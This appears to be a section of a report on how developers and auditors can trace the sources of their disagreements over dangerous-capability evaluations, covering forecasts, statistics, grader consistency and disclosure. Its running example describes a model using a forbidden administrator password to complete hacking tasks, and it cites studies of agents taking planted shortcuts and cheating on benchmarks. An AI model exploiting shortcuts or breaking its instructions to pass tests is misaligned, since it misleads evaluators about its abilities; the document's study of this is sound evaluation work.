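The institute's work on biological risk is closer to capability evaluations. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated a baseline risk of 0.3%, and 1.5% if language models had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

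Asking for a forecast on that assumption separates two questions that people often answer together, whether models will reach a level and how dangerous it would be if they did. Someone's overall risk estimate combines the answers:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(E \mid \neg C)$$

E is the epidemic and C is that models reach the level. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Chance that models reach the level | Annual risk if they do | Annual risk if they don't | Overall risk |
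|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 20% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.54% |
| Dan | 90% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.38% |
| Eva | 20% | 6% | 0.3% | 1.44% |

Dan and Eva seem to agree, but for different reasons. If tests showed that models had reached the level, Cara and Dan would both put the risk at 1.5%, while Eva would put it at 6%. A capability evaluation can therefore settle Cara's disagreement with Dan, but not her disagreement with Eva about what attackers could do with such a model.

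Leading models already far outscore expert virologists on a troubleshooting test of this kind, so people have less reason to argue about when models will reach that capability and more reason to argue about what follows from it.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may include risk from sources other than the models themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that people can read a conditional forecast in two ways. They can imagine changing only the condition, or they can consider what else would probably be true if it held. For example, a world with very capable models might also have more automated laboratories, which could raise the risk by themselves. A developer that wants to know the marginal risk of its model needs the first reading.

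The forecasts also don't establish how much risk is acceptable. An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices. Superforecasters were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also thought that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. One would expect this smaller increase if attackers face obstacles that laboratory skill doesn't remove.

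The forecasts fell into a notably narrower range once people had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Because they saw both, the narrowing doesn't show how much each contributed, so it doesn't establish that data reduced disagreement where argument had failed to in the adversarial collaboration. Some people may have moved because of the data, and others because they didn't want to be far from the group. The result still gives some reason to think that trials can reduce disagreement about biological risk.

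### Breaking arguments into premises

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in transcripts of Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, then extracted the conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

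The models labelled each premise as one of five types: a claim about present or past facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition, or a judgment about what is good or bad. They also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated.

To study disagreement about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. Models first checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. For the 7,526 pairs that were inconsistent, the models then searched for the conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a root if it would remain after the speakers had resolved the others.

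One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent AI. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments, three of which were root conflicts. One was a forecast, about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Another was causal, about whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones. In the third, which the models labelled factual, LeCun says that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk allows no second chance.

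The table gives the average share of each type of premise among the roots of disagreement about existential risk. The last column gives the share expected if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
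| Definitional (the remainder) | about 4% | about 6% |

The optimists and pessimists mentioned many facts but seldom disagreed about them. They disagreed much more often about causes and about what will happen. In arguments about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values appeared more often in arguments about AI companions, where people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be good. Value judgments made up a third of all conflicts there, but this was not significantly more than the expected share because there were so few conclusions to compare.

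### Do the premise types match the sources of disagreement?

Causal claims, forecasts and claims about present facts are all claims about the world, and together they make up about 85% of the roots of disagreement. That figure does not measure how much of the disagreement is factual uncertainty that research could remove, because the five types match the distinction between factual and interpretive disagreement only roughly, as examples from capability evaluations show.

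| Question in dispute | Type of premise | Source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| How many of its ten attempts did the model complete? | Factual | Factual uncertainty |
| Will the next model double novices' success rate? | Forecast | Factual uncertainty or different priors |
| Does a model's advice help novices at the bench? | Causal | Factual uncertainty or different priors |
| What counts as "significantly" helping? | Definitional | Words |
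| Is a doubling acceptable? | Evaluative | Values |
| Is a survey of 16 staff good enough evidence? | Evaluative | Burden of proof, or a difference over adequate support |
| Should the test be about novices or technicians? | None | Frame |

The types don't distinguish missing facts from different priors. A disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually gets the label "forecast" in either case.

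The method has no separate type for differences of frame and tends to leave them out, because it excludes pairs of conclusions that differ only in emphasis or concern different aspects of a topic. In one pair that the models classified as incompatible, the economist Paul Krugman concluded that current automation is not a qualitatively different threat from earlier changes, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded that talk of superintelligence distracts from problems such as job losses. The models identified no conflicting premises, because Krugman's argument is about how fast automation is eliminating jobs and Ng's is about which problems deserve attention. Koçak and colleagues therefore recorded no source for this disagreement, though it looks like a difference of frame.

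Other differences of frame may also be mislabeled. LeCun and Yampolskiy probably agree about most of the history of technology. The "factual" root of their disagreement is whether that history is a good guide to existential risk, and more historical research might not settle that.

The evaluative type, by contrast, can combine disputes that need different remedies. When the models' labels didn't fit the five types, Koçak and colleagues counted disagreements about whether evidence or methods justify a belief as evaluative. METR's doubts about Anthropic's survey would have the same label as a moral objection to releasing the model. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about whether a belief is justified. This limitation matters more for reviews of capability evaluations than for podcasts, since reviewers spend much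 of their time asking whether the evidence is good enough.

The percentages also depend on judgements by language models that people have only partly checked. Two doctoral students compared 200 extracted arguments with the summaries they came from and accepted 196 without reservation. But language models had also written the summaries, and the students didn't check the models' classifications of the disagreements, which produced the 40.1% figure.

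Koçak and colleagues anticipated the objection that a study of what people say would miss conflicts of value, because people often leave their values unstated. They reply that their method recovers unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found. They also cite the adversarial collaboration, which likewise traced disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs. The first reply is somewhat persuasive, since the method did find conflicts of value in arguments about AI companions. The second is weaker, because people asked only for the probability of a catastrophe have little opportunity to disagree about values. A developer and an auditor have to decide whether a risk is acceptable, so values could easily account for a larger share of their disputes than the 11.1% found in the podcasts.

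## Which tests tell the two apart in a particular dispute?

Averages from podcasts can't tell a developer and an auditor what their own dispute is about. They can find out by taking six steps, roughly in order of cost:

1. Read the same records.
2. Restate both claims without the disputed word.
3. Score the results under each side's rule.
4. Have graders mark the same runs twice.
5. Exchange priors and cost ratios.
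6. Ask each side what result would change its mind.

Suppose a developer gives a model 40 hacking tasks, each of which requires it to read a protected file on a practice network. The model gets the file in 14 tasks. In four of those, it uses an administrator's password that the testers left on the server that runs the tests, although the instructions forbid it to touch that server. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that "solves" at least 30% of the tasks. The developer counts the four shortcuts as failures, gets a score of 25%, and sees no need for the safeguards. An outside auditor counts them as successes and gets 35%, so she thinks the policy requires the safeguards.

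Models often take shortcuts when they can find them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and agents took them in about 57% of runs.

### Reading the same records

If the auditor has seen only a summary that reports 14 successes, she doesn't know about the shortcuts, and reading the logs might change her mind at once. The logs can also show whether a shortcut affected the score. A model might open a forbidden file and then do the task without using it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that a suspicious action doesn't make a score misleading if the action didn't affect it. In the example, the logs confirm that the model's method of getting the file required the password in all four runs.

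To count shortcuts, both sides need a written rule that someone else could apply. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, counted an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out an action whose purpose was clear from its commands. It did not require the agent to state its purpose, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. It included attempts that the agent later reversed. It also listed 11 borderline cases it excluded, so a reader with a stricter rule can add them back.

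Giving both sides the same records won't settle a factual question if the relevant fact was never recorded. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an AI judge checked the records of 90 runs for cheating after other auditors had ruled on them. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which those auditors had found cheating. It missed the other one because the record didn't include the script that prepared the training data. Two people who had read only that record might have agreed and both been wrong.

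### Dropping the disputed word

The developer and the auditor now agree about what happened in all 40 runs, but they still disagree about whether the model "solves" 30% of the tasks. Chalmers suggests testing such cases with what he calls the method of elimination. The two sides stop using the disputed word and any words they both accept as synonyms, such as "completes". They then look for a claim within the original dispute that they can state without those words and still disagree about. If they find one, the dispute isn't wholly verbal; otherwise, it probably is.

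When each side has its own definition, Chalmers replaces the word with two new ones. Here, "solves₁" could mean getting the file by any means, and "solves₂" getting it without breaking the instructions. Both sides accept that the model solved₁ 14 tasks and solved₂ 10. They might still disagree about any of these claims:

- The model would have got the file in the other four tasks if the password hadn't been there.
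- Attackers would often find a password like this on a real network.
- The policy is about solving₂.

The first two claims are factual, and the developer can test the first by removing the password. The third is still about what "solves" means. Chalmers would normally set such a claim aside, but the two sides can't, because the developer's obligations depend on it.

The method is less reliable for the most basic words. If two sides disagree about whether a risk is "acceptable", and they give up that word along with "tolerable", "worth it" and "should", they may have no way left to state a real disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion and gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". He thinks it is rare in a language like English. So if the two sides can't state their disagreement without the word "solves", that is good evidence that the dispute is verbal,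 but the same result with "acceptable" is not.

### Scoring under both rules

The next step is to find out whether the choice of rule changes the verdict, given how much data there is. For that, each score needs an interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of tasks. It collects the rates that would not make the observed result too surprising. A more common formula puts p̂ in place of p under the square root, which works badly in small samples. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, for example, that formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if there were no doubt left. In one simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), with 100 data points, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over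 LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

The table shows the results for the 40 tasks and for an imagined test with 400 tasks and the same proportions. It includes a third rule, under which the shortcut runs don't count at all.

| Treatment of shortcuts | Score | 95% interval, 40 tasks | 95% interval, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes (auditor) | 35% | 22.1% to 50.5% | 30.5% to 39.8% |
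| Count as failures (developer) | 25% | 14.2% to 40.2% | 21.0% to 29.5% |
| Discard | 28% | 15.8% to 44.0% | 23.4% to 32.6% |

With 40 tasks, all the intervals include the 30% threshold, so neither side knows whether the model is above it, even by its own scoring rule. Both are missing facts. If they shared a burden of proof, the choice of scoring rule wouldn't yet affect whether they wanted safeguards. Both would want them if they treated the model as dangerous until danger was ruled out, and neither would if they treated it as safe until danger was shown. They disagree about safeguards because each compares a single percentage with the threshold and ignores the interval around it.

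With 400 tasks, the auditor can be confident that the model is above the threshold under her scoring rule, and the developer can be confident that it is below the threshold under its own. The extra data hasn't brought them closer to agreement, so their disagreement now comes from the difference in scoring rules.

A larger test could also have ended the dispute. The rule affects the verdict only if the model's true success rate is below 30% when successes by shortcut are excluded and at least 30% when they are counted. Forty tasks are too few to show whether that is so. If the model had got the file without a shortcut in 160 of 400 tasks, it would have been above the threshold under either rule.

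The two sides can estimate in advance how many tasks they would need. If the observed share is a distance d from the threshold, the interval excludes the threshold when

$$n > \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{d^2}$$

For scores of 25% and 35%, d is 0.05, so the two sides need about 323 tasks. For scores of 28% and 32%, they would need more than 2,000, so they might do better to argue about the rule first.

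The developer could also fix the flaw and run the tasks again, as OpenAI did with its two hacking exercises. To measure how misleading a score is when a model used a shortcut, *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* takes the gap between that score and the model's score on the same task without the shortcut. If the model gets the file without the password in the four disputed tasks, the dispute about counting shortcuts may no longer matter. A fair rerun covers all 40 tasks, because rerunning only the four that the developer had counted as failures could raise the model's score but never lower it. If the model gets 10 files again, the developer has better evidence that the model can't do the other tasks as designed, but the auditor can still reply that real attackers don't have to do them that way.

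### Grading the same runs twice

The four shortcuts in the example are easy to recognise, but graders often have to use judgement. Suppose the developer's grader calls four of the 14 successes shortcuts and the auditor's grader calls none of them shortcuts. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three reasons why graders might differ. The instructions may be ambiguous, with more than one reasonable meaning, they may be vague about where to draw a line, or a grader may have made a mistake. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly word for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch person may recognise a slur from the Second World War. If asked whether the word is derogatory, they could give different answers without either making a mistake.

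*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) notes that a single overall score for agreement between graders doesn't separate these causes. To separate passing mistakes from lasting differences, both graders can mark the runs again a few weeks later, in a different order and without seeing their earlier marks.

Suppose that each time the first grader sees a certain run, she calls it a shortcut with probability a, while the second grader does so with probability b. The first grader's two marks match with probability a² + (1 − a)², and the two graders' marks match each other with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Averaging the two graders' agreement with themselves and subtracting their agreement with each other gives

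$$\frac{a^2+(1-a)^2+b^2+(1-b)^2}{2} - \big[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\big] = (a-b)^2$$

If both graders are in effect tossing a coin, each agrees with itself half the time and with the other half the time, so the gap is zero and they have no lasting disagreement. If one grader gives a particular verdict 90% of the time and the other gives it 10% of the time, each agrees with itself 82% of the time but with the other only 18% of the time. The larger the gap between self-agreement and mutual agreement, the more their standards differ.

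The calculation assumes that the graders don't remember their first marks. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval between ratings grew. A second round of grading on the same afternoon as the first may therefore mostly test memory.

Abercrombie's team had 16 people label 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and label them again two weeks later. They disagreed with their own earlier labels 25.8% of the time and with each other's 33.3% of the time, so most of the disagreement between them could have come from inconsistency. The team deliberately chose texts that earlier labellers had disagreed about, and people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. Still, a reviewer who sees two graders disagree once has little reason to assume that they have different standards.

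AI graders can be inconsistent too. When the same AI judge scored a record twice for *Open-Endedness Bench*, the median difference was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different judge it was 0.08.

A disagreement that persists when graders repeat a task can still be factual. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example of two graders who each judge twice whether a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of fractures, which it can. One grader, who has medical knowledge, marks the claim true both times, while the other marks it false both times and is wrong.

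Graders' reasons can help distinguish factual uncertainty from interpretive disagreement. Chew and colleagues analysed data from four people who labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained their labels. Two months later, the same people judged the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A grader who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake by their own standards. If they stand by it, they may have a different interpretation or may still lack a fact, which the other side can test by supplying the fact.

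In the example, the developer's grader marks the same four runs as shortcuts both times, because the instructions forbade the model to use the server. The auditor's grader marks no runs as shortcuts either time, because an attacker would have used the password too. Each grader stands by their reason after reading the other's. Neither carelessness nor an overlooked detail in the logs explains their disagreement.

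The second round can also differ from the first because the graders have changed how they judge. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people rescored some texts after agreeing very little about how subjective they were. Their new scores agreed with each other better than with their own earlier ones. With only the first round, their standards might have seemed incompatible.

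Knowing why graders differ helps in choosing a remedy. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how similar two words were and how toxic online comments were, and measured both how unsure each person was and how much people disagreed. For the 10% of items that people were least sure about, extra context reduced uncertainty by 21.4% in the word task and 25.7% in the comment task. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines written after a discussion reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%. But giving extra context for every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06% and 3.54%. A grader who can't tell what the model did would therefore benefit from longer log extracts, while two graders who are sure but disagree would do better to discuss the rule.

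### Swapping priors and cost ratios

The developer may have to decide on the release before anyone can run 400 tasks. In that case, the two sides can share the other inputs to their decisions: their priors and how much worse they think a miss is than a false alarm.

To keep the calculation short, suppose the model's true success rate, under whichever scoring rule one uses, is either 35% or 25%. The likelihood ratio for k successes in 40 tasks is

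$$\left(\frac{0.35}{0.25}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.65}{0.75}\right)^{40-k}$$

This is about 2.7 for 14 successes and 0.40 for 10, so the choice of scoring rule determines whether the result is evidence for or against the higher rate. Suppose the developer's prior for the higher rate is 20% and the auditor's is 60%. The developer thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants safeguards when the probability of the higher rate exceeds 20%. The auditor thinks a miss is 19 times as bad, so she wants safeguards when that probability exceeds 5%.

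They can now replace one input at a time:

| Scoring rule | Prior | Probability of the higher rate | Developer's cost ratio | Auditor's cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's | Developer's | 9% | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| Developer's | Auditor's | 37% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Auditor's | Developer's | 40% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Auditor's | Auditor's | 80% | Safeguards | Safeguards |

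The developer would want safeguards if it adopted any one of the auditor's three inputs, but the auditor would change her mind only if she adopted all three of the developer's. So even if the developer won a month-long argument about shortcuts, the auditor would still want safeguards.

People who already know the result can choose a prior or a cost ratio that gives the verdict they want, and many have no precise numbers in mind. Exchanging rough ranges may still be useful if the verdict is the same throughout the range. The auditor's verdict, for example, would be the same for any prior above about 12%, even under the developer's scoring rule and with 5% as her cut-off.

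### Asking what would change each side's mind

In the last step, both sides name results that would change their positions. Suppose they agree to wait for the 400 tasks. The auditor says she would drop her objection if the whole interval under her rule were below 30%, which requires the model to get at most 102 files by any means. The developer says it would add safeguards if the whole interval under its rule were above 30%, which requires the model to get at least 138 files without a shortcut.

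These answers are sincere and specific, but in the test they imagined, the model gets 140 files, 40 of them by shortcuts. That result meets neither condition, and they still disagree. They need to ask what would change their minds about the rule itself.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) published a method for this in 2016 called double crux. Two people who disagree about a claim look for a second claim they also disagree about, where changing either person's mind about the second would change that person's mind about the first. Chalmers has a similar test for whether a smaller question is part of a dispute. It is part of the dispute if reasonable people who came to agree on its answer, whatever that answer was, would then agree on the original claim.

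The claim that attackers often find such passwords on real networks might pass both tests. If it were true, the developer might accept that using one is a hacking skill and should count. If it were false, the auditor might accept that the model had exploited a quirk of the test. Security companies that test real networks could tell both sides how often they find such passwords. A dispute that 400 more tasks couldn't settle would then depend on a fact about networks rather than about the model.

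The developer might instead say that the policy is about what a model can do within its instructions, and that the shortcuts wouldn't count even if such passwords were common. The auditor might say she would count the shortcuts even if the passwords were rare, because the model had shown it would look for them. They would then disagree about what the threshold is for, and surveying networks to see how common the passwords are wouldn't resolve that.

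People may also fail to find a shared crux, or find one that resolves very little of their disagreement, as in Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

### Disputes with several causes

The steps are easiest to interpret when a dispute has one cause. The dispute between the developer and the auditor has at least three. Someone who watched them argue only about shortcuts might think the auditor was being stubborn when she lost that argument and still wanted safeguards. Finishing all six steps is safer than stopping at the first difference that looks important.

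Sometimes the causes are hard to separate even within one judgement. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests how agents fix software with visual interfaces, two reviewers independently annotated 32 records of agents at work. They agreed completely on whether the agent had seen the relevant behaviour of the interface, but less often on how it had interpreted what it saw. Many of their differences were between "not observed" and "unknown". Two reviewers could differ in this way because they define the labels differently, or because one thinks the record would have shown the behaviour if it had occurred. A clearer definition would help only with the first problem.

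### Cruxes that people don't mean

A party can name a crux that it doesn't intend to honour. Suppose the model gets 150 files without a shortcut, well above the 138 that the developer named, and the developer objects that the tasks were too easy. The objection might be correct, even though it looks insincere. A better sign is whether the developer would have made the same objection if the model had got only 90, since a low score is even more reassuring when the tasks are easy.

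A party can also offer a crux that it expects will never go against it. If the developer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the model gets 138 files, it gives up almost nothing by promising to act on that result. The auditor can check by asking the developer how likely that result is. If the developer gives a very low probability, the test probably won't settle anything, though a high probability doesn't prove that the promise is sincere.

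People can be honest about their cruxes and still be wrong. Someone might honestly believe she opposes a release because of a test score, and realize only after the score improves that her real reason is distrust of the company. The two sides can then go back to the earlier steps with that reason.

### Tests that nobody can run

Some tests would settle a dispute but are too dangerous to run. Nobody should let a model attack a working hospital's network to see whether it can break in, or have novices make a real pathogen. Researchers can use a safer substitute, but the two sides may then disagree about how well it predicts the result of the real test, which is another factual question.

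Other tests are safe but take too much work. If a specialist needs three days to build a realistic hacking task, 360 more tasks would take 1,080 days. Running each of the original 40 tasks ten times would take less work, but it would provide less information than 400 different tasks. The developer and the auditor could instead build new tasks in batches. But if they check the ordinary 95% interval after each batch and stop as soon as it excludes the threshold, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

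A dispute about a fact is still factual, rather than a matter of values, when nobody can settle it in time. The two sides should say so, even if for now they have to rely on their priors and a burden of proof to decide what to do.

### Calling the dispute by the wrong name

Each side may have a reason to misdescribe a dispute. A developer that expects to lose a factual argument can say that reasonable people disagree about what counts as hacking. If others accept this, the developer no longer has to run the test. An auditor whose prediction turned out wrong can say her real concern was always that companies shouldn't release hacking tools at all.

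Johansen and Rausand warn that people can also present a value judgment as a fact. "The data show that this model is safe" sounds stronger than "we think this much risk is worth taking", and it lets the developer avoid defending the judgment that the risk is worth taking. The auditor does the same if she says that the data show the model is dangerous when she means that she wouldn't accept a 5% chance of harm.

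Asking what each side would conclude from the opposite result can show whether it has mislabeled the dispute. If the developer says the question is one of values, the auditor can ask whether the developer would have cited a score of 5% as evidence of safety. If so, the developer was treating the question as at least partly factual. If the auditor says the question is factual, the developer can ask which score would satisfy her. If none would, they disagree about something other than the score.

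Even people with nothing to gain find it hard to say why others disagree. Abercrombie's team had two researchers with relevant training label the disputed texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they discussed their differences with a third researcher, the final labels still didn't explain how consistent people had been with themselves or with each other. A neutral referee who reads the developer's and the auditor's arguments and declares the dispute "factual" or "interpretive" may therefore be wrong. The two sides have more reason to trust the label if they have run the tests that could have contradicted it.

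## Which reporting, access and advance commitments make disagreements traceable?

A developer and an auditor need the logs to rescore a set of runs, and they need a dated scoring rule to tell whether it was written before the results. To separate missing facts from differences of interpretation later, they need records made early, some of them before the first run.

| Question in a later dispute | What should be on record | When to record it |
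|---|---|---|
| What did the model do? | Every run, including refusals and exclusions | During the test |
| How hard did the testers try? | Tools, prompts, attempts, further training, and the result on a positive control | During the test |
| What counts as a success? | The scoring rule | Before |
| Why would a success matter? | The threat model, and the assumptions that link the test to the harm | Before |
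| Which result would require safeguards? | The threshold and the burden of proof | Before |
| What did each side expect? | Each side's probabilities | Before |

The first two rows are enough to check a score, but checking a verdict takes all six.

### What published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool that collects evaluation results in one format and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and a third party had both reported a result, the third parties gave these settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

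For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Without the test settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the prompts, the model version or a mistake. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not just tests of dangerous capabilities. Software collected most of the entries, so some of the missing settings may be in documents it didn't read.

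The tool also traces each score to a particular test. For example, it identifies the score in "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" as accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Two people who both cite "MATH" can then check whether they mean the same test.

STREAM is a narrower reporting standard that covers chemical and biological evaluations. Reuel and colleagues classify it as a partial reporting framework that doesn't include a format for logs of individual runs, so a developer could follow it and still leave outsiders unable to rescore the results. Evaluation Cards includes only what is likely to appear in published documents. It leaves commitments made before a run to other systems, such as preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan before they collect data. A reader can therefore learn from a card how the testers scored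 a model, but not whether they had planned to score it that way.

### Why a result should reassure anyone

A developer can describe a test fully without explaining how the results led to its verdict. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of the four biology tests in the report and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why it still judged o3 to be below the threshold, or which result would have put it above. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after reporting six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

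An outsider who thought o3 was dangerous couldn't tell why OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI might have had reassuring evidence it hadn't published, in which case the outsider was missing a fact. Or it might have thought that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, which written tests don't measure, in which case OpenAI and the outsider were using different threat models. OpenAI could have explained which it was in one sentence.

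Even when a developer weighs many kinds of evidence and no single score decides the matter, it can name the evidence that mattered most. Some later documents do this much better. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report named a staff survey as its main evidence and set out the steps from that survey to "very low" risk, so METR could object to particular steps. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro also made its argument explicit. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations that validly assess the most advanced models.

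### Rules and assumptions fixed in advance

In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, the developer and the auditor argued about shortcuts after they knew the scoring rule would decide the verdict. If the developer had published its rule before the test, the auditor could have objected before either of them knew whom it would favour.

Developers have changed how many attempts a model gets at each task, which can greatly affect its score. Google DeepMind first gave its model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts on such tasks but later reported results for one. Allowing several attempts may well be more realistic, but when a developer chooses the number after seeing the scores, readers can't tell whether it had good reasons or just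 preferred the result.

Suppose a developer has five defensible ways to score a test, and a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe under any one of them. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one would make the model look safe would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

Real scoring rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower. An auditor can choose among rules just as freely to find one that makes a safe model look dangerous.

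Developers can record their assumptions in the same way. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A useful entry might read, "We assume that advice from a model can't replace laboratory skill. Our evidence is a trial with 153 novices using models from mid-2025. We will drop the assumption if a later trial shows that a model doubles novices' success rate." An auditor who disagrees can object to the evidence, its age or the doubling threshold, and each objection needs a different answer.

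Decision rules need to cover inconclusive results too. The developer and the auditor in the example each named a result that would change their minds, but the actual result met neither condition. With a rule such as "if the interval includes 30%, we will add the safeguards while we run more tasks", they would have known what to do. The rule wouldn't have settled whether this was the right burden of proof, but they would have had that argument earlier.

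If a plan is too sensitive to publish, a developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text. Practically any change to the text gives a different code, so an auditor who later reads the plan can confirm that it is the original. The code doesn't show that the plan was good, and the developer could still have filed several plans and revealed only the most convenient one.

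### What reviewers can check at each level of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, each combining a degree of access to the model with a degree of information about it.

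| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the output ("black-box") | Brief assertions, such as whether internal results conflict with the reviewer's | Whether the model does the reviewer's own tasks |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal workings and train it on new data ("grey-box") | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Whether training brings out more ability, and whether the developer's data support its stated confidence |
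| AL3 | See and alter all the internal workings ("white-box") | Full reports, thresholds and transcripts | Whether the developer's own runs give the same verdict under another scoring rule |

AL1 requires a lot of trust. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR learned from this that OpenAI saw no conflict, but someone else with access to the internal results might have seen one.

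Grey-box access, such as access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, can replace some sampling. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer with a probability of 0.1%. A reviewer who asks 20 times has a 98% chance of never seeing it, but a reviewer who can read the probabilities would find it after asking once. This works less well for long answers, because the model could express the same dangerous content in many ways.

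To separate facts from interpretation, reviewers may need information about the evaluation, such as transcripts and thresholds, more than access to the model. A reviewer who has white-box access but doesn't know the developer's threshold might show that a model can troubleshoot experiments without knowing why the developer cleared it. Given only transcripts and thresholds, a reviewer could see exactly where their conclusion diverges from the developer's, though not whether better elicitation would have changed the results.

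Reviewers also need time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues point out that, besides causing delay, a longer period gives the developer more time to change the model and release a version the evaluators never tested.

Developers have reasons to limit access. The probabilities that help a reviewer can also reveal a model's size and architecture, and a leaked list of weaknesses in its safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures used in other industries, such as on-site reading rooms and temporary accounts. Some of the technical tools they discuss are not yet efficient enough for very large models.

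*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. AAL-2 audits use more non-public information and cover the company as well as its models. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. So even a good audit today can't rule out that the developer has misled the auditor about the facts.

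### Incentives that look like disagreement

Developers earn money by releasing models, and auditors need developers' permission to test those models before release. Either incentive can produce agreement or disagreement that only appears honest.

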